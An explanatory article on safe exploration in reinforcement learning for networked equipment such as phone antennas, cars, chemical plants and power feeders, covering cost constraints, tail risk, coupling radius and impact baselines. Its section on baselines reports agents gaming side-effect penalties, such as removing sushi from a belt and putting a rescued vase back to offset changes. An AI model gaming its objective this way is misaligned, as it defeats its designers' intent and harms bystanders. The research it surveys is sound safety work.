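# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning on physical and networked systems: limiting harm to neighbouring components

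## Why learning by trial can harm more than the controlled component

Reinforcement learning builds a controller that improves with use. Engineers supply a number that measures success, rather than the right setting for every situation, and an algorithm adjusts the controller so that the number tends to rise. This is attractive for equipment that nobody can model exactly, and researchers have applied it to phone networks, cars, chemical plants and power grids. But the controller improves by acting, and some of its actions serve mainly to produce information. If the equipment is connected to other equipment, those actions affect that equipment too. *Safe exploration* is the study of how to get this information without causing damage.

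### One controller and one antenna

For example, a controller might set the tilt of a single antenna on a phone mast. Tilting the antenna down concentrates the signal near the mast, and tilting it up carries the signal further, into areas that other antennas serve. The *state* is the information the controller works from, here the current tilt, the number of connected phones and the signal strength they report. The *action* is one degree up, one degree down, or no change. After each action the controller receives a *reward*, a single number that is higher when the antenna's cell (the area it serves) does better. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action.

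*Value* is the total reward that a policy collects on average from a given state onwards. Later rewards usually count for less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor, say 0.9, once for every step of delay. A tilt can therefore have a poor immediate reward but a high value if it leads to better states later.

The antenna is the *target component*, the one whose settings the learning controller changes. A *neighbour* is any other component whose state or performance the target's action can affect, even if it is not physically close.

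### Why the controller must explore

The controller starts with no data on any tilt and can learn what a tilt does only by using it. A greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated reward, may stay at the first tilt that brings a decent reward even if a tilt two degrees lower is much better, because it never collects the data that would correct its estimate for the lower tilt. Designers therefore make the controller occasionally take an action other than the one it estimates to be best. An action that the controller takes wholly or partly to learn its effect is a *trial action*.

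The simplest way to explore is *epsilon-greedy* choice. With probability 1 − ε the controller takes the action that looks best, and with probability ε it picks at random from all available actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, tabulates the case of two actions and ε = 0.1. The action that looks better gets probability 0.95 and the other 0.05, because half of the random picks are the better-looking action. At that rate, a controller that decides once a minute, or 1,440 times a day, will take the worse-looking action about 72 times a day.

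For safety, it matters more that the 0.05 probability stays the same whether the two estimates are 5.1 and 4.9 or 9 and 1. Boltzmann exploration, an alternative in the same table, chooses actions with higher estimates more often. It gives the action with the lower estimate a 45 per cent chance when the estimates are close and almost none when they are far apart. This is safer only where the estimates are right, and the estimate for an action the controller has never used is a guess.

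Many settings are continuous, such as a steering angle, a valve opening or a power level. For these, designers commonly add random noise to the policy's output. If the output is a valve opening of 40 per cent and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about one action in twenty falls outside the range from 30 to 50 per cent. Most trials therefore stay close to the policy's original output. This is more reassuring in a plant that responds smoothly than in one running close to a limit.

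Neither recipe takes danger into account. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) criticises epsilon-greedy for this, and adds that exploration which follows a consistent plan over a longer time could do more harm than random choice. Murphy describes a mild form of this persistence, in which the controller holds a random action for several steps to avoid dithering. This often helps learning, but a bad setting that lasts ten minutes can easily be worse for a neighbouring component than ten bad minutes spread over a day, because heat, pressure and queues build up.

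### Putting a limit on harm

The usual way to write safety into the problem is to add a second number, a *cost*, that measures harm, and to cap it. The cap is a *constraint*: no amount of reward can buy it off, whereas a penalty merely subtracts from the reward. The result is a *constrained Markov decision process*, "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action and not on the earlier history:

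$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, *s* and *a* are the state and action at step *t*, *r* is the reward, *c* the cost, γ the discount factor, *d* the limit, and 𝔼 the average over all randomness in the policy and the system. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the standard formulation. Its version allows several costs with separate limits, so a designer could in principle give every neighbour its own limit. But the designer has to supply *c*, and if it measures harm only at the antenna, the constraint does not protect the neighbours.

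Even with a well-chosen cost function, the formula limits only the average cost per episode (a run from a start to a reset). In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give an example in which 90 of 100 episodes have no cost and 10 have a cost of 100. The mean is 10, which is below a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times that limit.

They then measured the size of this gap with five standard algorithms and a simulated robot that drives to a goal past hazards. Only constrained policy optimisation (CPO) kept its mean cost under the limit of 25. Its mean was 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also earned a reward of only 2.9, while three of the other algorithms earned more than 25. All four of the others exceeded the limit both on average and in the worst tenth. Each figure rests on three or four training runs, so the exact sizes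 are rough. Some methods can avoid such costly episodes, at least on other tasks. Tetteh and Fleming found that several methods brought the worst tenth within budget without a collapse in reward on two simulated walking and running tasks with a speed limit. The driving results still show that a satisfactory mean should not be taken as evidence that bad episodes are mild.

The same difficulty arises within a single episode because the cost is summed over time. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still produce isolated unsafe actions, and proposes converting the remaining budget into a limit on each action. For some equipment, only a limit at every step makes sense. Kushwaha and colleagues list the distance between cars, the pressure in a process vessel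 and the voltage on a grid, where violating the limit once may cause a collision, an explosion or a blackout. They also warn that such limits are significantly harder to handle than limits on a total.

Guarantees that hold "with high probability" do not rule out harm in individual runs either. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs during learning has an *expected* cost within the limit, but it states that an individual run may exceed that limit. Under such a guarantee, "safe with 99 per cent probability" does not mean that 99 trials in 100 do no harm.

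The formula also doesn't specify when the limit must hold. An algorithm can break the limit for ten thousand training episodes and still solve the problem if its final policy respects the limit. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a live network those episodes can disrupt people's phone calls. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy, it is typically impossible to guarantee that no limit-breaking policy runs during training. They therefore distinguish the violations that accumulate during training from those expected of the final policy.

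*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) states the stricter requirement that the policy in use must satisfy the limit in every learning episode. Its algorithm, SOOPER, relies on a cautious policy that exists before learning starts. At each step, SOOPER adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if the controller takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. When the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. In experiments with five random seeds on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get round three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward, and the measured average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning.

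The "typically impossible" claim therefore has exceptions, but they require prior knowledge. The proof assumes a fallback that is already safe and a model whose error bounds are correct. In industry, the fallback is a *baseline controller*, an existing controller that the operator accepts as safe enough to fall back on. Many networks and plants have one. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses an antenna baseline differently, by learning from recorded data of its actions. The race car's cost function included the tyres from the start, but it would not have included a neighbouring component that nobody had thought of.

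### Safe exploration and side effects

Amodei and colleagues sorted machine learning accidents by where things went wrong, and they put side effects and safe exploration in different categories. A *side effect* comes from the wrong objective. The designer rewards one task and in effect gives the rest of the environment no weight. Their example is a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. The harm would persist even with perfect learning and unlimited data. *Safe exploration* concerns harm done while learning a good policy. The objective may be correct, but the controller lacks the data to act well on it, and collecting that data causes the harm. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.

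A trial action that harms a neighbour outside the reward is both an exploration problem and a side effect. Suppose the antenna controller tries an upward tilt and the signal interferes with the next cell. This is an exploration problem because the harm occurs while the controller is trying actions to gather information, and a side effect because the reward covers only the antenna's own cell. Neither more data nor a broader reward is enough alone. More data will steer the controller away from harmful tilts only if the harm appears in the data as a lower reward or a higher cost. Otherwise, the controller will learn to keep using a tilt that helps its own cell and harms the neighbour. Adding the neighbour to the reward prevents this, but the controller may still have to cause the harm once, or many times, before its estimates reflect it.

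Amodei and colleagues accept that forbidding known bad actions works for a robot helicopter, where a fixed rule can force a climb whenever the ground is too close. They doubt that it can work for a power grid, because the designers would have to foresee every way the grid can fail. They also describe avoiding side effects as a stand-in for the broader goal of avoiding negative externalities, the economist's term for harm to parties outside a transaction. The term fits harm to a neighbouring component well, since that component's owner may gain nothing from the controller's improvement.

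### Why the harm escapes notice

Sometimes the reward measures only the controlled component. For example, a controller rewarded for signal strength in its own cell tilts the antenna up, which improves coverage at the edge of the cell. The tilt also increases interference for phones in the next cell and slows their downloads, but because the reward has risen, the controller will use that tilt again.

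Designers can avoid this by including harm to neighbours in the reward. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (2020) simulated 21 cells and defined each cell's reward as minus the logarithm of one plus the sum of the squares of three risk scores, for coverage, capacity and quality. The quality score represents interference with neighbouring cells. As an invented example, suppose a trial lowers the coverage risk from 1 to 0.5, leaves the capacity risk at 1 and raises the quality risk from 0 to 2. The reward falls from −1.10 to −1.83, which teaches the controller to avoid the change. Without the quality score, the reward would rise from −1.10 to −0.81, and the controller would learn to favour the change despite the added interference.

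Improving the reward function does not protect a neighbouring component if nobody observes that component. For example, suppose a car brakes harder than usual as a trial and stops with a comfortable gap in front, which is all its sensors record. Two vehicles back, out of the sensors' view, a van fails to stop in time.

Murphy uses the term partial observability for any situation in which the controller receives only part of the state. The standard remedy is to base each action on the history of observations, not just the latest one. This helps when the hidden part affects later observations, as a hidden corridor does for a robot in a maze. The van does not affect the front sensor's data, so even a long history of that data would not reveal it.

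The effect on the neighbour may also come late. A learning controller in a chemical plant cuts a cooling unit's water flow for five minutes to test how much pumping energy this saves, and its reward rises at once. The reactor on the same water loop warms slowly and reaches its temperature limit forty minutes later.

If the controller acts once a minute and the harm appears forty minutes later, about forty other actions come in between, and any of them might have caused it. Discounting also reduces how much the delayed harm counts in training. At a factor of 0.9 per step, harm forty steps away counts for about 1.5 per cent of its size. A factor of 0.99 would keep 67 per cent, but it would still be unclear which action caused the harm. Where training cuts each episode off after a set number of steps, as in the work of Wendl and colleagues, harm that appears after the cut is not counted in any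 episode.

A constraint alone solves none of these problems, because the constrained quantity, like the reward, has to be computed from measurements. A limit on the reactor's temperature protects the reactor only if the temperature reading reaches the controller while there is still time to restore the flow.

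## How a trial action reaches neighbouring components

The designer has to know which components a trial action can affect, how soon and how strongly, in order to get the right measurements to the controller in time. This depends on the *coupling*, the physical or network link by which one component's action changes another's state. Radio interference and voltage changes reach neighbouring components almost at once, the effect of braking takes a second or two to pass from one car to the next, and heat can take most of an hour to spread.

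### Antenna tilt and transmit power

A phone mast's antenna sends most of its power in a beam. *Data-driven Optimization and Transfer Learning for Cellular Network Antenna Configurations* (2025) gives an example in which the beam is 10 degrees high, measured between the angles at which its power falls to half the peak. If such an antenna stands 30 metres above flat ground and points 7 degrees below the horizon, the upper edge of the beam meets the ground about 860 metres away. Tilting the antenna up by one degree moves that point to about 1,720 metres, and after a second degree the edge no longer meets the ground.

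Phones in the next cell receive the extra power as interference. Their highest possible data rate is proportional to log₂(1 + r), where r is the ratio of the wanted signal to interference plus noise. If the interference doubles and r falls from 10 to 5, that rate drops by a quarter. The change is immediate, because radio waves cover a kilometre in about three microseconds.

Load spreads more slowly but can spread further. If a neighbouring base station's data rate falls to three quarters of what it was, it needs a third more airtime to send the same data. The extra transmission causes more interference in the cells around it, including some that the first antenna's signal barely reaches. Phones also tend to connect to the station with the strongest signal, so a new tilt moves the border between cells and switches some users to another station. These handovers take seconds, but the extra load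 may not matter until the next busy hour.

Raising transmit power also increases interference and moves cell borders, but it strengthens the signal everywhere in the beam, whereas changing the antenna tilt shifts signal strength between near and far ground. *Mathematical Cell Deployment Optimization for Capacity and Coverage* (2025) optimises borders, tilts and powers as one problem, adjusting each in turn while keeping the other two fixed.

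Tilting an antenna down can also cause harm, because a steep downtilt can leave holes in coverage, as *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns. How much of the benefit of downtilt goes to other cells depends on the density of base stations. *Optimal Base Station Antenna Downtilt in Downlink Cellular Networks* (2018) found that up to about 13 stations per square kilometre, the best downtilt helps mainly by reducing interference, and above that mainly by strengthening the wanted signal. That analysis gave every antenna the same tilt, so it doesn't show what one antenna's trial would do, but it suggests that in sparser networks an upward trial harms other cells more than the antenna's own signal would indicate.

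### Braking along a line of cars

Braking spreads backwards through traffic because drivers react late. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) describes a car changing lanes into a gap, which makes the driver behind brake to restore a safe distance. The next driver reacts after a delay and has to slow down a little more. Further back, cars stop completely and take longer to regain speed than the first car did, and a stop-and-go wave forms. A learning controller that brakes harder than usual as a trial can start the same sequence in dense traffic.

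The wave moves against the traffic at 15 ± 5 km/h, a range that *Linearized Theory of Traffic Flow* (2014) also reports, and single waves have travelled more than 10 kilometres. At 15 km/h, that distance takes 40 minutes. If stationary cars stand 7.5 metres apart, measured from one front bumper to the next, the wave reaches another car about every 1.8 seconds and passes through some 1,300 cars in each lane over 10 kilometres. According to *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems*, the wave passes through ramps and intersections without changing speed, so checking only as far as the next junction is not enough. Whether a small disturbance fades depends on what *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) calls string stability, meaning that the disturbance shrinks from each vehicle to the next.

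### Heat and material between plant units

In a plant, a change often travels with the material. Water flowing at one metre per second delivers a temperature change through a 200-metre pipe after 200 seconds. A tank on the way delays and smooths the change. If 0.4 cubic metres a minute flow through a well-mixed tank of 12 cubic metres, the outlet temperature takes 30 minutes to make 63 per cent of its eventual change. Material carries the change only downstream, unless a recycle stream or a heat exchanger brings it back. Heat crosses a wall in either direction. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats the zones of a building, which exchange heat this way, as a network.

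A five-minute cut in cooling can cause trouble forty minutes later, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a reactor holds five tonnes of watery liquid and produces 100 kW of heat. Without cooling, it warms by about 1.4 degrees in five minutes. If the reaction rate doubles with every ten degrees of warming, the reactor then produces about 10 kW more heat. If the cooling water is 30 degrees colder than the reactor, the restored flow removes only about 5 kW more heat than it did before the cut. The temperature therefore keeps rising after the trial ends, and is about 2 degrees above its starting point after forty minutes.

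### Voltage along a feeder

A feeder is a line that carries power from a substation to customers. A device that supplies power to the feeder raises the voltage at its connection point by roughly *RP/V*, where *R* is the resistance between that point and the substation, *P* is the added power and *V* is the voltage. Reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing net work, adds a similar term. If *R* is 0.2 ohms and a battery on a 400-volt feeder supplies 20 kW as a trial, the voltage at the battery's connection point rises by about 10 volts.

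Voltage rises by 5 volts for a customer halfway between the substation and the battery, measured by resistance, and by the full 10 volts for every customer beyond the battery. This happens within a fraction of a second. If the rise persists, equipment at the substation may respond after tens of seconds by changing the voltage for every customer it supplies, including those on other feeders.

### Why a finite radius can be enough

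An *impact check* predicts or measures a trial's effects on neighbouring components, then allows, changes, blocks or reverses the trial. It cannot cover an entire phone network, so the designer has to choose a *check radius*, which is how many links out from the target component the check extends.

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, provide a model in which such a cut-off can be justified. The network is a graph of *n* components. Each has its own state and action, and its next state depends only on its own action, its own state and the states of the components with a direct link to it:

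$$P\big(s(t+1)\mid s(t),a(t)\big)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_i\big(s_i(t+1)\mid s_{N_i}(t),\,a_i(t)\big)$$

Here *N*ᵢ is component *i* together with its directly linked components. The product means that, given the current states and actions, the components' next states are drawn independently. In Qu, Wierman and Li's traffic example, each component is a stretch of road. Its state is the number of vehicles waiting for each turn, and its action sets which turns have a green light. In their wireless example, two users are linked if they can send to the same access point, where simultaneous transmissions collide and both fail, so linked components need not be physically close. Both examples let a component's state also depend on its neighbours' actions, which they say requires only a simple change of notation.

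Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the value that component *i* collects if the network starts in state *s*, takes the joint action *a* once, and follows its usual policies afterwards. *Exponential decay* holds with constants *c* and ρ, where ρ is below 1, if

$$\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s',a')\big|\le c\,\rho^{\,k+1}$$

whenever the two starting points differ only in components more than *k* links from *i*. To apply this to a trial, take *i* to be a component more than *k* links from the target. Changing the target's action once then changes that component's value by at most *c*ρᵏ⁺¹. If this is small enough to tolerate, the impact check can leave the component out.

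The general guarantee holds because an effect crosses at most one link per step, so a change more than *k* links away cannot alter component *i*'s reward before step *k* + 1. If rewards lie between 0 and r̄, the change can alter the reward by at most r̄ in each step from then on. With a discount factor γ, these differences add up to at most r̄γᵏ⁺¹/(1 − γ). Decay therefore holds with *c* = r̄/(1 − γ) and ρ = γ, however strongly the components are coupled.

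The argument requires bounded rewards, because an unlimited loss could outweigh any discount. It also requires each component to choose its action from its own state alone, because a controller that reads distant sensors lets an effect jump several links in one step. In *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) give a weaker guarantee for policies that read states up to *m* links away. The guaranteed decay rate is then γ^(1/(m+1)), which is 0.965 instead of 0.9 when γ = 0.9 and *m* = 2. They assume any faster decay rather than deriving it.

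*Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) extends exponential decay to values that combine rewards with weighted constraint costs, so a designer can apply it to harm treated as a separate cost.

### How large the radius has to be

Suppose rewards go up to 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The general guarantee then has *c* = 10 and ρ = 0.9. To keep the change in a distant component's value to 0.1, or 1 per cent of the largest possible value, the designer needs 10 × 0.9ᵏ⁺¹ ≤ 0.1. The smallest radius *k* that satisfies this is 43. If weak coupling gave ρ = 0.3 with the same *c*, the radius would be 3. On a square grid where each component has four direct links, a radius of 43 covers 3,785 components, compared with 25 for a radius of 3. Many networks have fewer than 3,785 components, so in practice the general guarantee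 often requires checking every component.

The bound can also make distant harm look smaller than it is, because it decays through discounting and not because the physical effect weakens. If the stop-and-go wave passes one car per step and each step lasts 1.8 seconds, it reaches the 44th car after about 80 seconds. By then a reward of 1 has a weight of less than 0.01, so the bound on the change in that car's value is below 0.1, even though the driver still has to stop.

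To choose a radius that reflects the physics, the designer needs evidence that the coupling itself is weak. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, measure coupling with a coefficient *C*ᵢⱼ. It is the largest change, on a scale from 0 to 1, that a change in component *j*'s current state can cause in the probabilities of component *i*'s next state. For *i* itself, the coefficient also covers changes in its action. If each component's coefficients add up to at most some number below 1, decay holds at that rate even without discounting. With a sum of 1/3 and rewards up to 1, a radius of 2 keeps the change to 0.1. Discounting at 0.9 multiplies the rate by 0.9, which is one way to get ρ = 0.3. Qu, Lin and colleagues also show that decay can fail altogether when there is neither such a condition nor discounting.

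Much physical equipment would not pass this test. A reactor at 80 degrees will still be near 80 degrees a second later, and one at 20 degrees will still be near 20. The two sets of next states do not overlap, so the reactor's coefficient for itself is already close to 1 before the designer adds any neighbour. An antenna whose state includes its current tilt has the same problem. A longer time step would lower the reactor's coefficient, but it may also give the effect time to cross several links.

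Even when a small radius is valid, it bounds the effect on each component separately, and small effects can add up. With *c* = 10, ρ = 0.3 and a radius of 3 on an unlimited square grid, the value of each component outside the radius changes by at most 0.081, but the bounds for all of them total about 2. The definition also covers only a single trial action. If the controller deviates from its usual policy at every step, the bound grows by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ), which is ten in this example. Value is an average, so a drop of 0.1 might mean a 1 per cent chance of losing the full 10.

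A very large radius also has a drawback when the check relies on a learned estimate of the neighbours' values. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, separate the error caused by ignoring distant components from the error caused by representing the remaining ones with a limited set of features. Widening the radius reduces the first error but may increase the second if the number of features stays the same.

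### Where the model fails

The rule that effects cross one link per step does not hold for the battery on the feeder. The voltages along the line and the power flowing through it must balance at every moment, so a change at one point shifts the voltage at many others at once. Drawing a direct link between every pair of customers would represent this, but everyone would then be one link away and the radius would exclude nobody. Resistance shared with the target would be a better measure of exposure than the number of links.

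Other quantities on a grid do fit the model, so the fit depends on the variable as well as the equipment. Ren and colleagues use the model for the synchronisation of generators, where each generator's phase (its position in the alternating-current cycle) shifts according to its difference from the phases of the generators linked to it.

Shared links cause a difficulty similar to that of voltage. If twenty cells send their traffic over one data cable and a trial in one cell uses all its capacity, the other nineteen slow down, including any whose radio signals don't overlap with that cell's. Similarly, a trial in one cooling unit can reduce the water pressure in other units on the same main. A map of radio interference or of adjacent rooms would not show these links.

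A long time step can also make distant components direct neighbours. At 1.8 seconds per car, a braking wave passes about 33 cars in a minute. If the controller acts once a minute, its model needs a direct link from the first car to all 33, or it will put the effect in the wrong place.

Delay causes a different problem because the model allows the next state to depend only on current states. Hot water already in a pipe is part of the current state, and if the model omits it, the next unit appears to warm without a cause. The designer can add sections of pipe as extra components, but this increases the number of links. If the effect outlasts the observation window, as the reactor's slow warming easily can, no choice of radius helps.

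### Estimating the coupling

Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to replace the worst case with the coupling of the system at hand. Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, split the coupling into an environment part and a policy part:

$$C^{\pi}\le E^{s}+E^{a}\,\Pi(\pi)$$

Each symbol is a table with one entry per pair of components. *E*ˢ measures how strongly one component's state affects another's next state, *E*ᵃ does the same for actions, and Π(π) measures how strongly each controller reacts to a change of state. In the simplest example, component 2 copies whatever action component 1 takes, so a worst-case test gives the strongest possible coupling. But if component 1's controller barely reacts to component 1's state, a disturbance in that state hardly reaches component 2.

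The largest eigenvalue of the combined table then bounds how fast disturbances fade. With a discount of 0.99 and a largest eigenvalue of 0.5, Chakraborty and colleagues find that the decay factor falls to 0.01 after about 7 links, compared with about 458 from discounting alone. Their test also works for one-way coupling, as in a production line. In their example, each of two units depends on its own past with strength 0.6, and the first also affects the second with strength 0.6. The coefficients for the second unit add up to 1.2, so the older test fails, but the largest eigenvalue is 0.6, so the new test succeeds. Both tests still fail for equipment that holds its state almost unchanged from one step to the next.

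The result describes a disturbance in a component's state, but a trial changes the action directly. The first link therefore transmits the trial at the full strength in *E*ᵃ, however weakly the controller's policy normally responds to the state. Chakraborty and colleagues reduce the policy part by raising the temperature of a Boltzmann-type policy, which makes its choices more random and less dependent on the state. At the extreme, the controller picks every action at random. The certified coupling is then at its lowest and disturbances in state fade fastest, but the controller is constantly taking trial actions.

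Components can do this calculation locally, adding up the effects within *k* links by exchanging *k* rounds of messages, which gives a practical test of whether that radius is enough. Chakraborty and colleagues assume the two environment tables are known, but on a real network someone has to measure them.

*Causality Meets Locality* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a method that learns from data which variables around a component influence its next state, and proves how much data this takes. The amount grows almost in proportion to the number of observed variables and with the inverse square of the signal strength, so a link half as strong takes about four times as much data to find. The method identifies which links exist but not how strong they are, so it cannot supply the missing tables. The accompanying error bound still decays only at the discount rate.

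The proof also assumes that effects do not cancel exactly, but control equipment is often designed to cancel them. For example, a regulator that holds a neighbour's voltage steady masks most of a trial's effect in the data, and the link may become visible only when the regulator reaches the end of its range.

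## Deciding how much harm to a neighbour is acceptable

Even when the designer knows which neighbours a trial can reach, the impact check still needs a rule for how much harm to allow. For example, an operator might accept a trial tilt if download speeds in the six surrounding cells fall, on average, no more than 2 per cent below what the baseline controller would have achieved. This rule combines four choices: the baseline for the comparison, the quantity measured (download speed), the method of combining the neighbours' results (an average) and the limit (2 per cent). Changing any of them can change whether the same trial passes.

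### Comparing with the value before the trial

The simplest baseline is the neighbour's value just before the trial. It needs no model, but using it means counting every later change as an effect of the trial. If a neighbouring cell slows by 10 per cent between five and six o'clock because people are leaving work, a harmless trial at five will fail the check. Late in the evening, a harmful trial may pass because falling traffic offsets the slowdown it causes.

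A controller penalised for such changes may also learn to prevent them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, using a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. The agent only had to reach a goal square. Without a penalty, it left the sushi alone most of the time. With a penalty for moving away from the starting state, two of the three penalty types made it take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. Similarly, an antenna controller penalised for the evening slowdown in a neighbouring cell might learn to cut its own cell's power every evening.

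Small losses can also add up unnoticed. If each trial slows a neighbour by 1 per cent and the check compares its speed only with the speed just before that trial, ten trials in a row can each stay within a 2 per cent limit and together leave the neighbour almost 10 per cent slower.

### Comparing with doing nothing

A better baseline is a prediction of what the neighbour's value would have been if the controller had done nothing. The evening slowdown appears in both the prediction and the measurement, so subtracting one from the other removes it. In the restaurant example, agents with this kind of baseline did not interfere with the sushi.

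The designer still has to decide when the imagined inaction begins. If it begins at the start of the episode, the agent may undo its own useful work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. With several of the penalties, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

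Their remedy was *stepwise inaction*, which replaces only the agent's latest action with doing nothing. The agent is then penalised once for each change, at the time it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it. All the penalties passed the vase test with this baseline.

A stepwise inaction baseline can miss delayed harm. Suppose a plant controller cuts a cooling unit's water flow at minute 0. At minute 10, the baseline is the state the plant would be in if the controller had done nothing at minute 9. That state already includes the cut, so the controller isn't penalised for the reactor's warming. Krakovna and colleagues correct for this by simulating the plant forward with and without the latest action, assuming no further actions in either case, and comparing the results. The controller is then penalised for the later warming as soon as it cuts the flow.

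This creates a new problem. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it. Similarly, the plant controller would gain nothing by restoring the cooling early. Krakovna and colleagues therefore now recommend starting the baseline at the beginning of the episode, although this allows offsetting again. To prevent harmful offsetting, they suggest rewarding every state in which the task remains done.

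Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider the problem unsolved. They object that if the reward for reaching a finished state is large enough to stop the agent undoing its work, it may also make the agent ignore harm in that state. They add that many tasks have no finished state, which is true of running antennas and cooling units.

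For trial actions, a reasonable compromise is to start the inaction baseline when the trial starts, keep it running until the effects have faded, and count only losses. Reversing a harmful trial early then reduces the penalty. Helping a neighbour adds no penalty, so the controller has none to avoid by undoing the help. The vase test gives this some support, because penalties that counted only irreversible losses did not cause offsetting, even when the inaction baseline began at the start of the episode.

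### When doing nothing is not an option

For a moving car, "no action" could mean holding the steering wheel still, releasing the pedals or returning control to the driver. Holding the wheel still on a winding road causes a crash. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that an agent judged against this baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues also warn that inaction can be disastrous for any task that needs continuous control.

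A running plant has the same ambiguity. Doing nothing to a cooling valve could mean leaving it 40 per cent open, closing it or shutting down the whole unit. If the baseline is a closed valve, the reactor is predicted to overheat, and almost any trial looks harmless by comparison. If the baseline is a fixed opening, the result depends on whether the load changes during the trial.

The two research groups also disagree about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, while Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent should not have to prevent harm it did not cause. If the equipment already has a baseline controller, that is usually the best choice. It largely satisfies both groups, since the operator already accepts it as safe and it would be running if the trial were not. However,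 if the controller already harms a neighbour, the comparison treats that harm as normal.

The designer must also predict what the baseline controller would have done and how the neighbours would have responded. The 2018 experiments used a perfect model of the environment to find the outcome of doing nothing, but no live network has such a model. Prediction is harder still when outcomes depend on chance. In another example from the 2020 paper, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase in 10 per cent of cases. The outcome should be compared with what this person would have done on this visit, rather than with an average over all visits, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to make that comparison outside a simulator. If a neighbouring cell's speed varies by 10 per cent from one evening to the next, an engineer cannot tell from a single evening whether an 8 per cent drop came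 from the trial.

Even a perfect prediction would not be enough in systems that magnify small changes. In dense traffic, one lane change may alter the position of every nearby car within minutes. Lindner and colleagues explain that a penalty on all differences then either stops the agent from acting or, if its weight is small enough, allows real harm. The check therefore needs a quantity that distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones.

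### Measuring lost options

*Relative reachability*, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced, counts the states that an action makes harder or impossible to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

Here *s* is the current state, *s′* is the baseline state and *S* is the set of all |*S*| states. In the simplest, deterministic version, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it cannot. If all ten states of a small system are reachable from the baseline state but only seven are reachable after the trial, the measure is 0.3. A discounted version also counts states that are still reachable but take longer to reach.

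Relative reachability improves on a simple test of reversibility because it takes the size of the damage into account. In one experiment, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and no route allowed it to restore the starting state exactly. A reversibility penalty was therefore at its maximum whatever the agent did, so the agent took the shortest route, which left the box stuck in a corner. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

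This measure is better at detecting permanent damage than temporary disruption. If a trial slows a neighbouring cell for an hour and it then recovers, every state is still reachable and the undiscounted measure is zero, even though calls may have dropped. The measure also concerns what the learning agent can reach, not what the neighbour can do. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that comparing all pairs of states is impractical beyond very small simulations.

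### Measuring proportional loss

Internet engineers have a more practical measure for a similar problem. A congestion control algorithm sets how fast a computer sends data, and a new one can slow everyone else on a shared link. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index*, define the harm to an existing connection as

$$h=\frac{x-y}{x}\;\text{ if more is better,}\qquad h=\frac{y-x}{y}\;\text{ if less is better,}$$

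where *x* is its performance alone and *y* its performance with the new connection present. In their example, a video call runs at 15 megabits per second with a delay of 40 milliseconds. A flatmate's file transfer reduces the speed to 10 and raises the delay to 50, so the speed harm is 0.33 and the delay harm 0.2. The scale for delay needs care when setting a limit, because a harm of 0.5 means that the delay has doubled.

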